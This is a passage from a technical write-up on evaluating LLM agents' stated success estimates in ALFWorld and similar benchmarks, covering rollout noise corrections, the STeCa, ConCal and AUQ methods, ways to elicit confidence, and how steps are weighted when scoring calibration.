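This noise makes good estimates look bad. Let *c* be the agent's estimate, *p* the true success rate from the state, and *k* the number of successes in *N* independent rollouts. Write the measured rate as *k*/*N* = *p* + *e*, where the sampling error *e* has mean 0 and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Then

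$$E\left[(c - k/N)^2\right] = E\left[(c - p - e)^2\right] = (c-p)^2 - 2(c-p)\,E[e] + E[e^2]$$

The middle term is zero, which leaves

$$E\left[(c - k/N)^2\right] = (c-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

If the true success rate is 0.6 and the agent's estimate is also 0.6, the first term is 0. With five rollouts, the second term is 0.24/5 = 0.048, so even a perfect estimate appears to be off by about 0.22, the square root of 0.048.

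The correction is to subtract the noise. The true *p* is unknown, and putting *k*/*N* in its place gives a value that is slightly too small on average, by a factor of (*N* − 1)/*N*. Dividing by *N* − 1 instead of *N* fixes that. For *M* states, the corrected mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\left(c_i - \frac{k_i}{N}\right)^2 - \frac{\frac{k_i}{N}\left(1-\frac{k_i}{N}\right)}{N-1}\right]$$

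Suppose the mean squared gap over 200 states with five rollouts each is 0.073 and the mean correction is 0.048. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.025, and the square root gives a typical error of 0.16. Without the correction, the typical error would appear to be 0.27. The corrected value for a single state can be negative, so only the average over many states is meaningful.

Neither the correction nor more rollouts of the same game will remove the part of the gap that comes from what the agent can't see, such as which cabinet holds the mug. One could build a version of the game for each unopened cabinet, with the mug inside that cabinet, then replay the same actions in every version and average the results, but this would multiply the computation needed.

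### Many states or many rollouts

For judging a group of estimates, one rollout from each of many states is usually the best use of a fixed budget. Suppose an evaluator wants the average success rate over all the states where the agent said about 0.6. If the true rates in that group vary with variance $\tau^2$, then *M* states with *N* rollouts each give an average whose variance is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{MN}$$

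If the total number of rollouts *MN* is fixed, increasing *M* shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The following figures are for 500 rollouts, assuming the true rates average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| States | Rollouts from each | Standard error of the average |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.096 |

One rollout per state requires no replay, because the recorded run already supplies an outcome. Hathidara uses this approach. The offline experiments use one recorded run per game and label every step with that run's outcome. The online experiments use six runs per task, all from the start. Counting steps as separate tests is misleading, because all the estimates from one episode share a single outcome. Hathidara notes that the offline error ranges treat steps as independent and so understate the uncertainty.

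Repeated rollouts are worth running when the question is about particular states. They can show whether one action made success less likely, or whether an agent's estimates of 0.3 in one kitchen and 0.7 in another are both right. The correction above also requires them, because with one rollout per state the mean squared gap is the Brier score, and the data can't be used to separate the agent's errors from chance variation in the outcomes.

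Two rollouts per state are enough for that purpose. The correction is 0.25 for each state where the two disagree and 0 for each state where they agree. A sensible plan might be to run two rollouts from each of several hundred states, plus 50 from each of a few states of special interest.

Running 50 rollouts from every state would take a lot of computation. With four states in each of the 134 unseen games, it would require 26,800 rollouts, or about 400,000 model calls at 15 steps per rollout. *TSR* (2026), which uses rollouts from intermediate points to search for better training runs, also reports that these rollouts require additional computation.

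### How much ALFWorld results vary from run to run

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* has the clearest data on how often an agent succeeds from the same state. In the extended version of this November 2025 workshop paper, an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini attempted 15 ALFWorld tasks, covering all six task types, up to 20 times each at temperature 1. Every run began at the start of the task, so the results are success rates from the initial state only.

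The method treats each task's success rate as unknown and describes it with a Beta distribution, which is commonly used for quantities between 0 and 1. If the distribution before any runs is Beta(*a*, *b*), then after *k* successes in *N* runs it is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *N* − *k*). With *a* = *b* = 0.5, the distribution's average is 3.5/6 = 0.58 after three successes in five runs and 5.5/6 = 0.92 after five in five, so it stays below 1 even when every run succeeds.

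The agent failed 4 of the 15 tasks when run once on each at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it completed two of those four in at least 10 of 15 runs each. Even the hardest task had a success rate of at least 3%, with probability 0.9. But the 11 successes at temperature 0 overstated the agent's reliability, since the probability that at least 11 tasks had success rates above 0.9 was below 10⁻⁸.

That last comparison is slightly unfair, because an agent with a success rate of 0.8 on a task will usually succeed in a single run, and that doesn't imply it always will. But the overall success rate at temperature 0, 73%, was also above the 95% range for the average at temperature 1. Some of this gap may be real, because an agent that always picks its most likely word may be better at these tasks. Either way, the outcome of a temperature-0 run is a poor substitute for the success rate of an agent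 that samples.

The study also tested a way to use fewer runs by choosing which task to repeat next. After each run, the method picked the task whose next result was expected to most reduce uncertainty about how many tasks have success rates above 0.9. On ALFWorld, it needed 47% fewer runs than repeating the tasks in turn to get equally close to the answer from all the stored runs. The advantage almost disappeared when closeness was measured against a simple count of tasks whose observed success rate was above 0.9.

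The 0.9 threshold is also the wrong target for calibration. A calibration test has to distinguish a success rate of 0.3 from one of 0.5, but the method stops running a task once its rate is clearly below 0.9, which may leave too few runs to tell the two apart.

### STeCa's rollouts

Wang and colleagues measured success from intermediate states in both ALFWorld and VirtualHome as part of their training method, STeCa. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on expert runs, then had the resulting agent explore the same tasks. To score an action, they let the agent continue from that point five times at temperature 1 and used the share of successful runs as the score.

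They compared this score with the score of the expert action just before it. If $\hat r$ is the share of successful rollouts after an action, the rule flags the agent's action $\hat a_{t+1}$ as a mistake when

$$\hat r(\hat a_{t+1}) - \hat r(a_t) < \delta$$

with $\delta = 0$ in both environments. Any fall is enough, so three successes after the expert's action and two after the agent's next one would count as a mistake.

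Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the run up to the first such action, along with the action the expert took instead. GPT-4o wrote a thought in which the agent recognizes its mistake and decides on the expert's action, and the rest of the expert's run completed the example. They then trained the agent on these corrected runs, its own successful runs, and expert endings for failed runs. They gave more weight to corrected runs that differed more from the mistaken ones.

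To check the scores, the paper plots them along expert runs. In both environments, the share of successful rollouts rises steadily as fewer steps remain. This is good evidence that the scores are informative, even though each is based on only five rollouts. The paper also reports that flagged actions lower the chance of success, but this follows from the rule used to flag them.

The agent's chance of success rises along expert runs because the expert chooses better actions than the agent would. When the agent acts for itself, even sensibly, its chance of success stays the same on average, because the chance at any point is already the average of its chances after each thing that could happen next.

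In the mug kitchen from the previous section, the agent has 12 actions left and six closed cabinets to search in random order, and its success rate is 0.5. If the first cabinet it opens is empty, it has enough actions left to search two of the remaining five, and the rate falls to 0.4. Opening that cabinet was as sensible as opening any other, but STeCa's rule would flag it even with unlimited rollouts.

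With five rollouts, chance adds many more false alarms. Suppose an action is harmless and the true success rate is 0.6 both before and after it. Let *X* and *Z* be the numbers of successes in the five rollouts after the action and the five before it. The two counts are equal with probability 0.252, and otherwise each is equally likely to be the lower. The chance of a flag is therefore

$$P(X < Z) = \frac{1 - 0.252}{2} = 0.374$$

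The same calculation works for actions that help or hurt.

| True success rate before and after the action | Chance that the rule flags it |
|---|---:|
| 0.6, then 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.6, then 0.6 | 37% |
| 0.6, then 0.4 | 63% |

The rule flags 37% of harmless actions and misses 37% of actions that cut the success rate by a third. If the success rate stays at 0.6 through three harmless actions in a row, the rule has an 86% chance of flagging at least one of them.

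Adding rollouts while keeping the threshold at zero makes false alarms more frequent. With 50 rollouts, ties are rarer, so the rule flags 46% of harmless actions. Ignoring falls smaller than 0.2 reduces this to about 3% with the same number of rollouts. Wang and colleagues describe a flagged action as one whose score is "significantly lower", but they define $\delta$ as zero or more, so their rule cannot ignore small falls.

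These errors seem to have done limited harm to the training. Wang and colleagues also trained agents with scores from GPT-4o, which rated each action after seeing a few scored examples, in place of the rollouts. These agents succeeded in 74.9% of unseen ALFWorld games, compared with 76.1% for agents trained using rollouts, a difference of less than two games in 134. Both sets of scores may have been good enough, or the training may depend more on the expert's corrections than on exactly where they are inserted. Noise that is tolerable in training data would still be a serious problem when testing whether an agent that estimated a 0.6 chance of success should have estimated 0.4.

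### STeCa's recovery test

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their agent can recover after a mistake. For each environment, they collected 100 seen and 100 unseen cases, each a run that ends in a flagged action. They replayed each run, including the mistaken action, to recreate the state of the home, then let the agent take over and recorded whether it finished the task. STeCa did better than the other training methods. On the unseen VirtualHome cases, its success rate was 14.8% higher, in relative terms, than that of IPR, which trains on pairs of better and worse partial runs.

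They then repeated the test but stopped the replay just before the mistaken action. STeCa's success rate barely changed, while the other methods succeeded noticeably more often without the mistake. This suggests that many of the flagged actions were harmful, even though the rule for flagging them was noisy, and that STeCa had learned to undo them.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 100 seen cases come from the dataset of corrected runs, which is also used to train STeCa, and Wang and colleagues do not say that they held these cases out. The agents ran at temperature 0, so each case amounts to a single trial. At a success rate near 60%, the 95% interval for 100 trials is about 50% to 70%.

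STeCa uses "calibration" to mean recovering from a mistake, so the test measures success rates and never compares predictions with outcomes. An agent that recovers well could still estimate its chance of success at 0.9 every time and be badly overconfident.

The study shows that replaying a run and letting the agent continue is practical in both VirtualHome and ALFWorld. A calibration test would also require asking the agent for a success estimate at each replayed state and running it from there many more times. Wang and colleagues list the amount of computation their rollouts require as a limitation, even though they ran only five per action.

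### Sharing continuations between runs

ConCal, a continuation-sharing method that appeared in October 2026, is meant to give better action scores without new rollouts. During training, the agent attempts each task eight times from the start, and these runs often pass through the same state. An existing method, GiGPO, scores each action by what happened later in its own run, which is like measuring a success rate with one rollout. ConCal shares these later outcomes among runs that reach the same state.

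Two visits match if they belong to the same task and have the same previous observation, the same action and the same resulting observation. Let *Y* be a visit's own score, $\mu$ the average score over all matching visits, and *n* the number of different runs among them. The new score is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n+1}\,Y + \frac{n}{n+1}\,\mu$$

Suppose three runs pass through the same point and two of them succeed. Ignoring the discount explained below, their own scores are 1, 1 and 0, which average 2/3. ConCal gives the two successful runs 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75 and the failed one 0.5. The method then passes these scores back to earlier steps, so that shared points later in a run also influence an action's score. On ALFWorld, 55.4% of actions led directly to a point shared with another run, and passing scores back raised the share of actions influenced by such points to 92.5%. The extra computation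 took about 0.04 seconds per batch, compared with 109 seconds for the runs.

To see whether the scores had improved, the study split each task's eight runs into two sets of four and used the scores from one set to predict the results in the other. On ALFWorld, ConCal reduced the squared error in the differences between actions by 34.3%. Most of that reduction came from making the differences smaller, since shrinking the single-run scores by the same amount without changing their order gave most of the same improvement. ConCal ordered pairs of actions correctly 61.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% before, which is about ten more pairs out of 405. The agent trained with ConCal still succeeded more often, at 94.3% compared with 90.9% for GiGPO.

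In ConCal, a success earns 10 points, discounted by 5% for each step needed to reach it, so a guaranteed success 20 steps away scores about 3.6. These scores are therefore not success probabilities, but setting the reward to 1 and removing the discount would put them on the probability scale.

The matching rule is a harder problem because, as the study acknowledges, it ignores the rest of the agent's history, anything hidden in the home and the number of steps left. A visit at step 5, with 45 actions left, can match one at step 45, with 5 left. This may be acceptable for training, where only the comparison between actions matters, but in a calibration test the rule would average together states with very different success rates. An agent that correctly gave a high estimate at step 5 and a low one at step 45 would seem wrong at both.

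*Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It trains agents to return to earlier points in ALFWorld and other environments, and compares continuations only if the task, environment state and retained history are all the same. Under this rule, the agent may still carry different lessons from abandoned attempts. If an evaluator excluded those lessons and also required the same step number, ordinary runs that happened to begin with the same actions would provide extra rollouts from their shared states without additional runs. Runs at temperature 1 soon diverge, so most of these rollouts would come from the first few steps, and later states would still need replay.

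## Getting an estimate from the agent

Checking a success estimate means comparing it with the success rate from rollouts. The simplest way to get the estimate is to ask the agent for it after each action. Researchers have also computed confidence from the probabilities a model gives its own words, from the agreement among repeated samples, and from a separate query to the same model. The table compares these four methods. The number of model calls is for one pass through ALFWorld's 134 unseen games, with 15 steps per game and one estimate per step.

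| Method | What to ask or compute | Model calls | Typical fault |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Stated confidence | The agent writes its chance of success after each action | 2,010 | Too high, and sometimes missing |
| Token probabilities | Entropy or log-probability of the words the agent just wrote | 2,010 | Reflects the choice of words, not the outcome |
| Agreement among samples | Share of six sampled actions that are the same | 12,060 | Low when several actions are equally good |
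| Separate query | The model reads the task and history and gives a chance of success | 4,020 | Too trusting of plausible work |

### Asking the agent directly

An agent can state its confidence in only a few extra words per step, but the question has to specify which event the confidence refers to. For example, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask for a "confidence level" between 0 and 1 and an explanation, without stating what the confidence is in.

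One of their printed runs shows why it matters whether a confidence refers to the next action or the whole task. The task is to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. The agent finds the bowl on a desk that has no lamp, then looks around, picks the bowl up and puts it down until its 50 steps run out. On its third-to-last action, it examines the bowl and gives a confidence of 0.95. That is reasonable as the chance of successfully examining a bowl it is already holding, but far too high as the chance of finishing the task, because the agent has not found the lamp.

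In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used a better question, asking coding agents for the probability that they would succeed before running out of their 70 tool calls. A household version might be: "You have used 18 of 50 actions. From 0 to 100, how likely are you to complete the whole goal before the limit?" In VirtualHome, the prompt would also have to explain which final state counts as success. None of the studies in this section used VirtualHome.

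### Missing answers

Agents sometimes leave out the number, in which case Hathidara's software records 0.5. This hardly matters in the live ALFWorld runs, where the untrained agent wrote a readable number at 97.8% of steps. In recorded runs from WebShop, a simulated online shop, it did so only 8% of the time, so the scores there mostly reflect the 0.5 default.

Take the earlier agent that gives 0.9 before every success and 0.8 before every failure, and so has an AUROC of 1. Suppose it writes the number in only a share *f* of cases, regardless of the outcome, and the software fills in 0.5 for the rest. When both numbers in a pair are present, the ranking is right. When only the success has a number, the ranking is also right, but when only the failure has one, it is wrong, and these two cases cancel out. All other pairs are ties. The measured AUROC is therefore

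$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} f^2$$

With *f* = 0.08, this is 0.503, so a perfect ranking looks like random guessing. The default of 0.5 also distorts calibration. Each filled-in value adds exactly 0.25 to the total squared error, whether the episode succeeds or fails. If a fifth of the episodes succeed, the default is 0.3 above the success rate.

The effect is visible in Hathidara's recorded ALFWorld runs, where the untrained agent's AUROC is 0.517 over all steps and 0.610 over the steps where it wrote a number. Dropping the missing steps doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent may be most likely to break the format when it is confused. An evaluator should store a missing answer as blank, so that nobody mistakes it for a real answer of 50. The evaluator should also report how many answers are missing and compute the scores both with and without the default.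 Another option is to ask the agent again, which takes one more call.

### Reading the model's word probabilities

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each position it gives every possible token a probability. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. For an output of *L* tokens, the mean entropy is

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{v} p_l(v)\,\log p_l(v)$$

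where $p_l(v)$ is the probability of token *v* at position *l*. Low entropy means the model had a clear favorite at most positions, so the usual confidence score is $-\bar H$. The sequence log-probability uses only the tokens the model actually chose, $w_1$ to $w_L$:

$$\log P(w_1 \dots w_L) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_l(w_l)$$

Neither measure requires an extra call to the model, but both require its token probabilities, which many companies don't provide for their best models. Neither measure is a probability of success, so researchers have to use past episodes to fit a conversion to one before they calculate expected calibration error (ECE).

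For a small untrained model, these scores can predict success better than the model's stated confidence. On the recorded ALFWorld runs, Hathidara reports an AUROC of 0.741 for mean entropy and 0.706 for log-probability. Both are well above the AUROC for stated confidence, even when counting only the steps where the model wrote a number. The tenth of steps with the lowest entropy succeeded 4.22 times as often as average, compared with 1.55 times for the tenth with the highest stated confidence. The entropy of the last token alone was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.531. Training made stated confidence the better predictor.

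Zhang and colleagues defend stated confidence because token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, and because the agent can use a written explanation to work out what to fix. They acknowledge that stated confidence gets worse in models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters. Hathidara's model is about that size.

Their point about wording applies to the mug kitchen from the earlier sections. When an agent chooses at random among six closed cabinets, the entropy at the cabinet number is log 6, or about 1.79, whether the agent has time to search all six cabinets or only one. An agent stuck in a loop may have very low entropy because its history makes the next useless action easy to predict.

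### Sampling several actions

Another approach is to sample the next action *N* times from the same history and measure how often the samples agree. If $a_k$ is the *k*-th sampled action, the agreement is

$$A = \max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_k = a]$$

Zhang and colleagues include a baseline that samples six actions at temperature 0.7 and takes the most common one. It succeeded in 69.5% of ALFWorld games, compared with 63.6% for a plain agent, and its confidence at the last step had an ECE of 0.185, compared with 0.306. The extra sampling improved both success and calibration, but it takes six model calls per step instead of one.

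Agreement on the next action is still a poor estimate of the chance of success. With a limit of 50 steps, the agent in the mug kitchen is certain to finish, but six sampled actions will involve several different cabinets. Sampling complete attempts instead of single actions would avoid this problem, but that is the rollout procedure, which a robot in a real kitchen can't run.

### Querying the model separately

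In a separate query, the evaluator shows the model the task and what has happened so far, then asks only for an estimate. If the evaluator does this in a copy of the conversation and discards the answer, neither the question nor the estimate can affect what the agent does next, as they could if they stayed in its history.

In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared this with other prompts on 30 Minecraft tasks, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. They tested GPT-4V and two models fine-tuned for the game, MineLLM and STEVE. Each agent gave separate confidences in what it perceived and in its planned actions.

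| Prompt | GPT-4V, ECE / AUROC | MineLLM, ECE / AUROC | STEVE, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain question | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.58 |
| Separate query | 0.21 / 0.76 | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.69 |
| Reason step by step, then estimate | 0.16 / 0.83 | 0.34 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.72 |
| Make a plan, then estimate | 0.15 / 0.82 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.67 |
| Give several answers with probabilities | 0.17 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.68 |

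The plain question did worst on both scores in all three models. Because the test was so small, that consistency is more convincing than any single gap. Having the agent reason first worked better than a separate query and needs only one call. Yu and colleagues also added exploration to the plain question by having the agent sample alternative actions, reinterpret the scene and consider hypothetical situations. With all three additions, GPT-4V reached an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, about the same as with step-by-step reasoning.

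These results apply only partly to household agents. Yu and colleagues averaged the confidence over the steps of five episodes, which gives an estimate for the task but is little help in judging whether a particular attempt is going well. Prompting the agent for reasoning or a plan may also change its actions and therefore its success rate.

### Before, during or after the attempt

Before its first action, an ALFWorld agent has no way to tell which drawer holds the egg it needs, so its success estimate can only be based on how often similar tasks in similar rooms succeed.

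The first-step estimates from Hathidara's untrained agent barely separated successes from failures. At temperature 0, it gave exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks in a test. At temperature 1.0, its first-step estimates had an AUROC of 0.562, which rose to 0.689 when the first three steps were scored together. For a 14-billion-parameter version, the AUROC rose from 0.599 to 0.722. With these models, it is worth waiting for one or two replies from the game, since an operator can still step in while most of the agent's actions remain.

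In coding, estimates made after an attempt are not always better than those made before it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, built on the same model, estimate the chance of success on 100 programming tasks. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it could also read the proposed solution. The estimates made before the attempt had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models tested (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex), although the differences were within sampling error. They attribute this to plausible-looking solutions reassuring the reviewer. After the attempt, the GPT reviewer's estimates averaged about 0.73, while the true success rate was 0.35.

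Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but roughly doubled the cost. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions, so subtracting a fixed amount from each would have worked as well.

The two coding studies found different trends in estimates made during the attempt. Kaddour and colleagues found that the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.58 a quarter of the way through to 0.17 at three quarters, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself after every tool call, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Only four of their ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first step. The trends may differ because an onlooker takes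 a half-finished run as a sign of trouble, while the agent doing the work takes it as progress. This is a guess, since the models and tasks also differed.

In ALFWorld, an estimate made after the episode is nearly worthless, because the episode's length already gives away the outcome.

### Agentic Uncertainty Quantification

Zhang and colleagues use an agent's stated confidence to steer the agent as well as to describe it. They are concerned that an early mistake stays in the agent's history and that the agent treats it as fact in later steps. Their method has two parts and requires no training.

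In the first part, memory, the agent writes a confidence estimate and an explanation after each action, and both stay in its history. The explanation covers the agent's concerns, what information might be missing and what else it considered. An agent that wrote "I see a bowl, but no lamp" at one step will read that again at the next, which should make it more likely to look for the lamp.

The second part is reflection, which starts when the confidence is below a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.85. The agent reads its own explanation and proposes a new action that addresses the concerns. It does this in three parallel samples at temperature 0.7, and each sample can go through up to three rounds if its confidence stays below the threshold. The method then scores each proposed action by

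$$S(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k\,\mathbf{1}[a_k = a]$$

where $c_k$ is the confidence attached to sample *k*, and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose two samples propose going to the shelf, with confidences 0.85 and 0.75, and the third proposes examining the desk again, with 0.95. The shelf scores 1.60/3 = 0.53 and the desk scores 0.95/3 = 0.32, so the agent goes to the shelf. It then stores the new confidence in memory.

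Agents that see only their last five exchanges take an additional step. If the best score is still below $\tau$, the agent reads its full history and reflects again. When only two of three samples agree, the score can't exceed 0.67, however high their confidence, so with $\tau = 0.85$, any disagreement among the three triggers this step.

An episode produces a list of confidences, $c_1$ to $c_T$, and Zhang and colleagues reduce it to one number in three ways:

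$$C_{\text{last}} = c_T, \qquad C_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t, \qquad C_{\text{min}} = \min_t c_t$$

Taking the minimum assumes that an episode is only as reliable as its least certain step. In the failed bowl run, the last value is 0.85, the mean is 0.80 and the minimum is 0.65. In the same game, the agent using the full method found the lamp on a dresser and finished in ten actions, with values of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80.

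The table compares the method with ReAct, a standard prompt in which the agent reasons in words before each action. It also shows results for each part of the method on its own.

| Score | ReAct | Memory only | Reflection only | Full method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **ALFWorld** | | | | |
| Success rate | 63.6% | 65.7% | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| ECE, last | 0.306 | 0.109 | 0.205 | 0.174 |
| ECE, mean | 0.286 | 0.160 | 0.207 | 0.162 |
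| ECE, minimum | 0.255 | 0.104 | 0.131 | 0.093 |
| AUROC, last | 0.913 | 0.963 | 0.958 | 0.968 |
| AUROC, mean | 0.783 | 0.841 | 0.856 | 0.905 |
| AUROC, minimum | 0.667 | 0.807 | 0.774 | 0.791 |
| **WebShop** | | | | |
| Success rate | 29.3% | 31.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% |
| ECE, last | 0.335 | 0.185 | 0.209 | 0.188 |
| ECE, mean | 0.342 | 0.221 | 0.242 | 0.215 |
| ECE, minimum | 0.329 | 0.138 | 0.262 | 0.210 |
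| AUROC, last | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.874 | 0.888 |
| AUROC, mean | 0.758 | 0.775 | 0.791 | 0.782 |
| AUROC, minimum | 0.608 | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.755 |

The ALFWorld figures come from the 140 seen games, with a limit of 50 steps, so they are not evidence about new rooms. The WebShop figures come from 140 sampled shopping tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models but do not name the one behind these results. They score ReAct's confidence, but their printed ReAct prompt does not ask for a confidence estimate, so they presumably added the same request to it.

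### How much of the improvement is better calibration

The rise in success is probably real. The full method won 20 of the 51 ALFWorld games that ReAct lost and lost 5 of the 89 that ReAct won. If the method made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

But raising an overconfident agent's success rate also reduces its ECE, even if its confidence stays the same. If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its success rate. On that assumption, ReAct's average last-step confidence was 0.636 + 0.306 = 0.942, and the full method's was 0.743 + 0.174 = 0.917. Average confidence fell by only 0.025, and the other 0.107 of the drop in ECE came from the higher success rate.

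Memory alone is better evidence. With it, the agent won only three more games than ReAct, yet last-step ECE fell from 0.306 to 0.109, so its stated confidence must have dropped a lot. Rereading past doubts seems to have caused this agent's drop in confidence. Reflection then raised its confidence again, which is why the full method has a worse last-step ECE than memory alone.

The Brier scores need the same adjustment. Always estimating the base rate would score 0.232 for ReAct and 0.191 for the full method. The second score is lower because the full method's success rate is further from one half. ReAct scored 0.258, 0.272 and 0.236 with the last, mean and minimum confidence, all worse than this constant estimate. The full method scored 0.218, 0.198 and 0.176, so it beat the constant estimate only with the minimum.

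ReAct's last-step AUROC of 0.913 does not show foresight. In a successful ALFWorld episode, the agent gives its last confidence with the action that completes the task, such as putting a hot potato on the countertop. In a failed episode, it usually gives it at step 50, when it may still be looking for the potato. These two situations are easy to tell apart, and doing so does not help an operator. With the minimum confidence, ReAct's AUROC is 0.667, and episode length raises even that figure somewhat, since a longer run has more chances to produce a low number. All three reductions require the finished episode. A fair test of foresight would use the confidence at a fixed step, or the lowest value up to that step.

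Reflection also raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that successful runs usually start with high confidence and have little room to rise, while in hopeless runs the agent sometimes reasons its way into confidence in a bad plan. The procedure probably contributes too, because it keeps requesting new answers until the confidence reaches the threshold. If an agent's answers vary between requests, this rule will raise the recorded confidence even when the plan is no better. In a separate test of thresholds, with the full history and $\tau$ = 0.85, confidence rose in 95.7% of reflections, from an average of 0.741 to 0.835. Evaluators should therefore keep the confidence from both before and after reflection.

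The same test shows how coarse the stated confidences are. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps that triggered reflection from 35.5% to 77.3% and more than doubled the number of model calls, from 1,000 to 2,097. Success rose from 87.9% to 92.1%. These runs presumably used a stronger model than the main table. All 50 confidences in the failed bowl run are multiples of 0.05. If that is typical, it would explain the jump in reflection, because a stated 0.85 passes the lower threshold and fails the higher one.

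### The memory method on five other models

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested the memory part again with five models. The agent gave a confidence and an explanation after each action, which the software discarded in one condition and kept in the history in the other. The prompts were otherwise the same, so this is close to an independent check of the result above. The AUROC is for the last-step confidence on standard ALFWorld.

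| Model | Success, discarded | Success, kept | AUROC, discarded | AUROC, kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.5% | 68.5% | 0.849 | 0.949 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 72.9% | 70.8% | 0.879 | 0.765 |
| GLM-4.7 | 83.1% | 70.9% | 0.762 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.1% | 38.9% | 0.899 | 0.536 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.4% | 33.3% | 0.860 | 0.715 |

Keeping the confidence improved GPT-5.1's results on both measures and worsened the other four models' results on both. Each condition had 100 tasks, so a ten-point difference in any one model's success rate could be due to chance. (The success rates are not whole percentages, so some of the 100 episodes must be missing from them.) Even so, the decline in four of the five models is a good reason not to assume that the benefit Zhang and colleagues found will carry over to another agent.

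All five models were overconfident in both conditions, on ALFWorld and on the other benchmarks. Matsnev suggests that an agent that has just chosen an action tends to justify it. To counter this, the paper splits the question in two. Before acting, the agent rates how much the request leaves unclear, from 0 to 1. If the rating is 0.5 or more, it asks the user to clarify. After choosing an action, it gives its confidence as before.

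To test this, Matsnev made half the ALFWorld goals vague, for example by asking for a mug to be put "somewhere". The split helped agents recognize the vague requests. For GPT-5.1, the F1 score, which combines the share of vague requests caught with the share of questions that were warranted, rose from 0.538 with memory alone to 0.638. The agents were still overconfident. But the two numbers call for different responses from an operator, since answering a question about where the mug should go takes much less effort than taking over the task.

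Asking the agent for more numbers may lower its success rate. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, success fell from 28.6% with the discarded confidence to 27.8% with memory and 27.0% with the additional question. Matsnev attributes this to the agent dividing its reasoning between the task and the questions about it. The total drop is 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about one point, so the evidence is weak. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 did about as well with both questions as with one.

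Matsnev also tried multiplying the confidences of all the steps, and found that on ALFWorld the result mostly reflects the number of steps. For GPT-5.1 with discarded confidences, the product had an AUROC of 0.909. Replacing every confidence with a random number between 0 and 1 gave 0.916, and dividing 1 by the number of steps gave 0.957. The paper's formula takes the *T*-th root of the product, which should remove most of this effect, because the root would average about 0.38 for random numbers in a run of almost any length. But the published figures fit a plain product, which shrinks with every step.

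## Scoring the estimates against the outcomes

An agent that states its confidence after every action produces dozens of estimates per episode, but each episode has only one outcome. Before scoring, an evaluator has to decide whether to count each step, episode or task as one case. This choice can change the expected calibration error (ECE) by half, even with the same estimates.

### Steps, episodes and the base rate

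Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 episodes, each time in 10 steps, and fails in the other 80 after 50 steps. The successes contribute 200 steps and the failures 4,000, so about 5% of the steps belong to a success. An evaluator who treats every step as a separate case therefore compares the estimates with a base rate of about 5%, although the agent succeeds in 20% of episodes.

Hathidara's untrained 7B agent succeeded in 20.1% of its ALFWorld episodes, but those episodes accounted for only 5.7% of its steps. If every failure ran to the 30-step limit, the successes averaged about seven steps.

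The agent's average estimate was nearly the same over all steps (0.475) as over the first three (0.477), but its ECE was 0.419 over all steps and 0.277 over the first three. Each ECE is almost exactly the average estimate minus the base rate, so the agent's estimates were too high at nearly every level of confidence, and the two ECEs differ almost entirely because the base rates differ.

If an operator checks on the agent at a random moment, the agent is most likely in the middle of a long failure, and its chance of success is 5.7%. An agent that is calibrated at each step is also calibrated over all steps, however they are weighted. But if the agent in the first example always estimates 0.2, it is right at the start of every episode and about 0.15 too high on average over all steps. Another agent might estimate 0.35 at the start, lower its estimate later, and end up with the same pooled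 error, even though an operator would want to treat the two agents differently.

Using fixed steps avoids the problem, as it does when choosing states for rollouts. If the evaluator wants a single number, weighting each step by one over the length of its episode counts every episode equally.

### Bins and small samples

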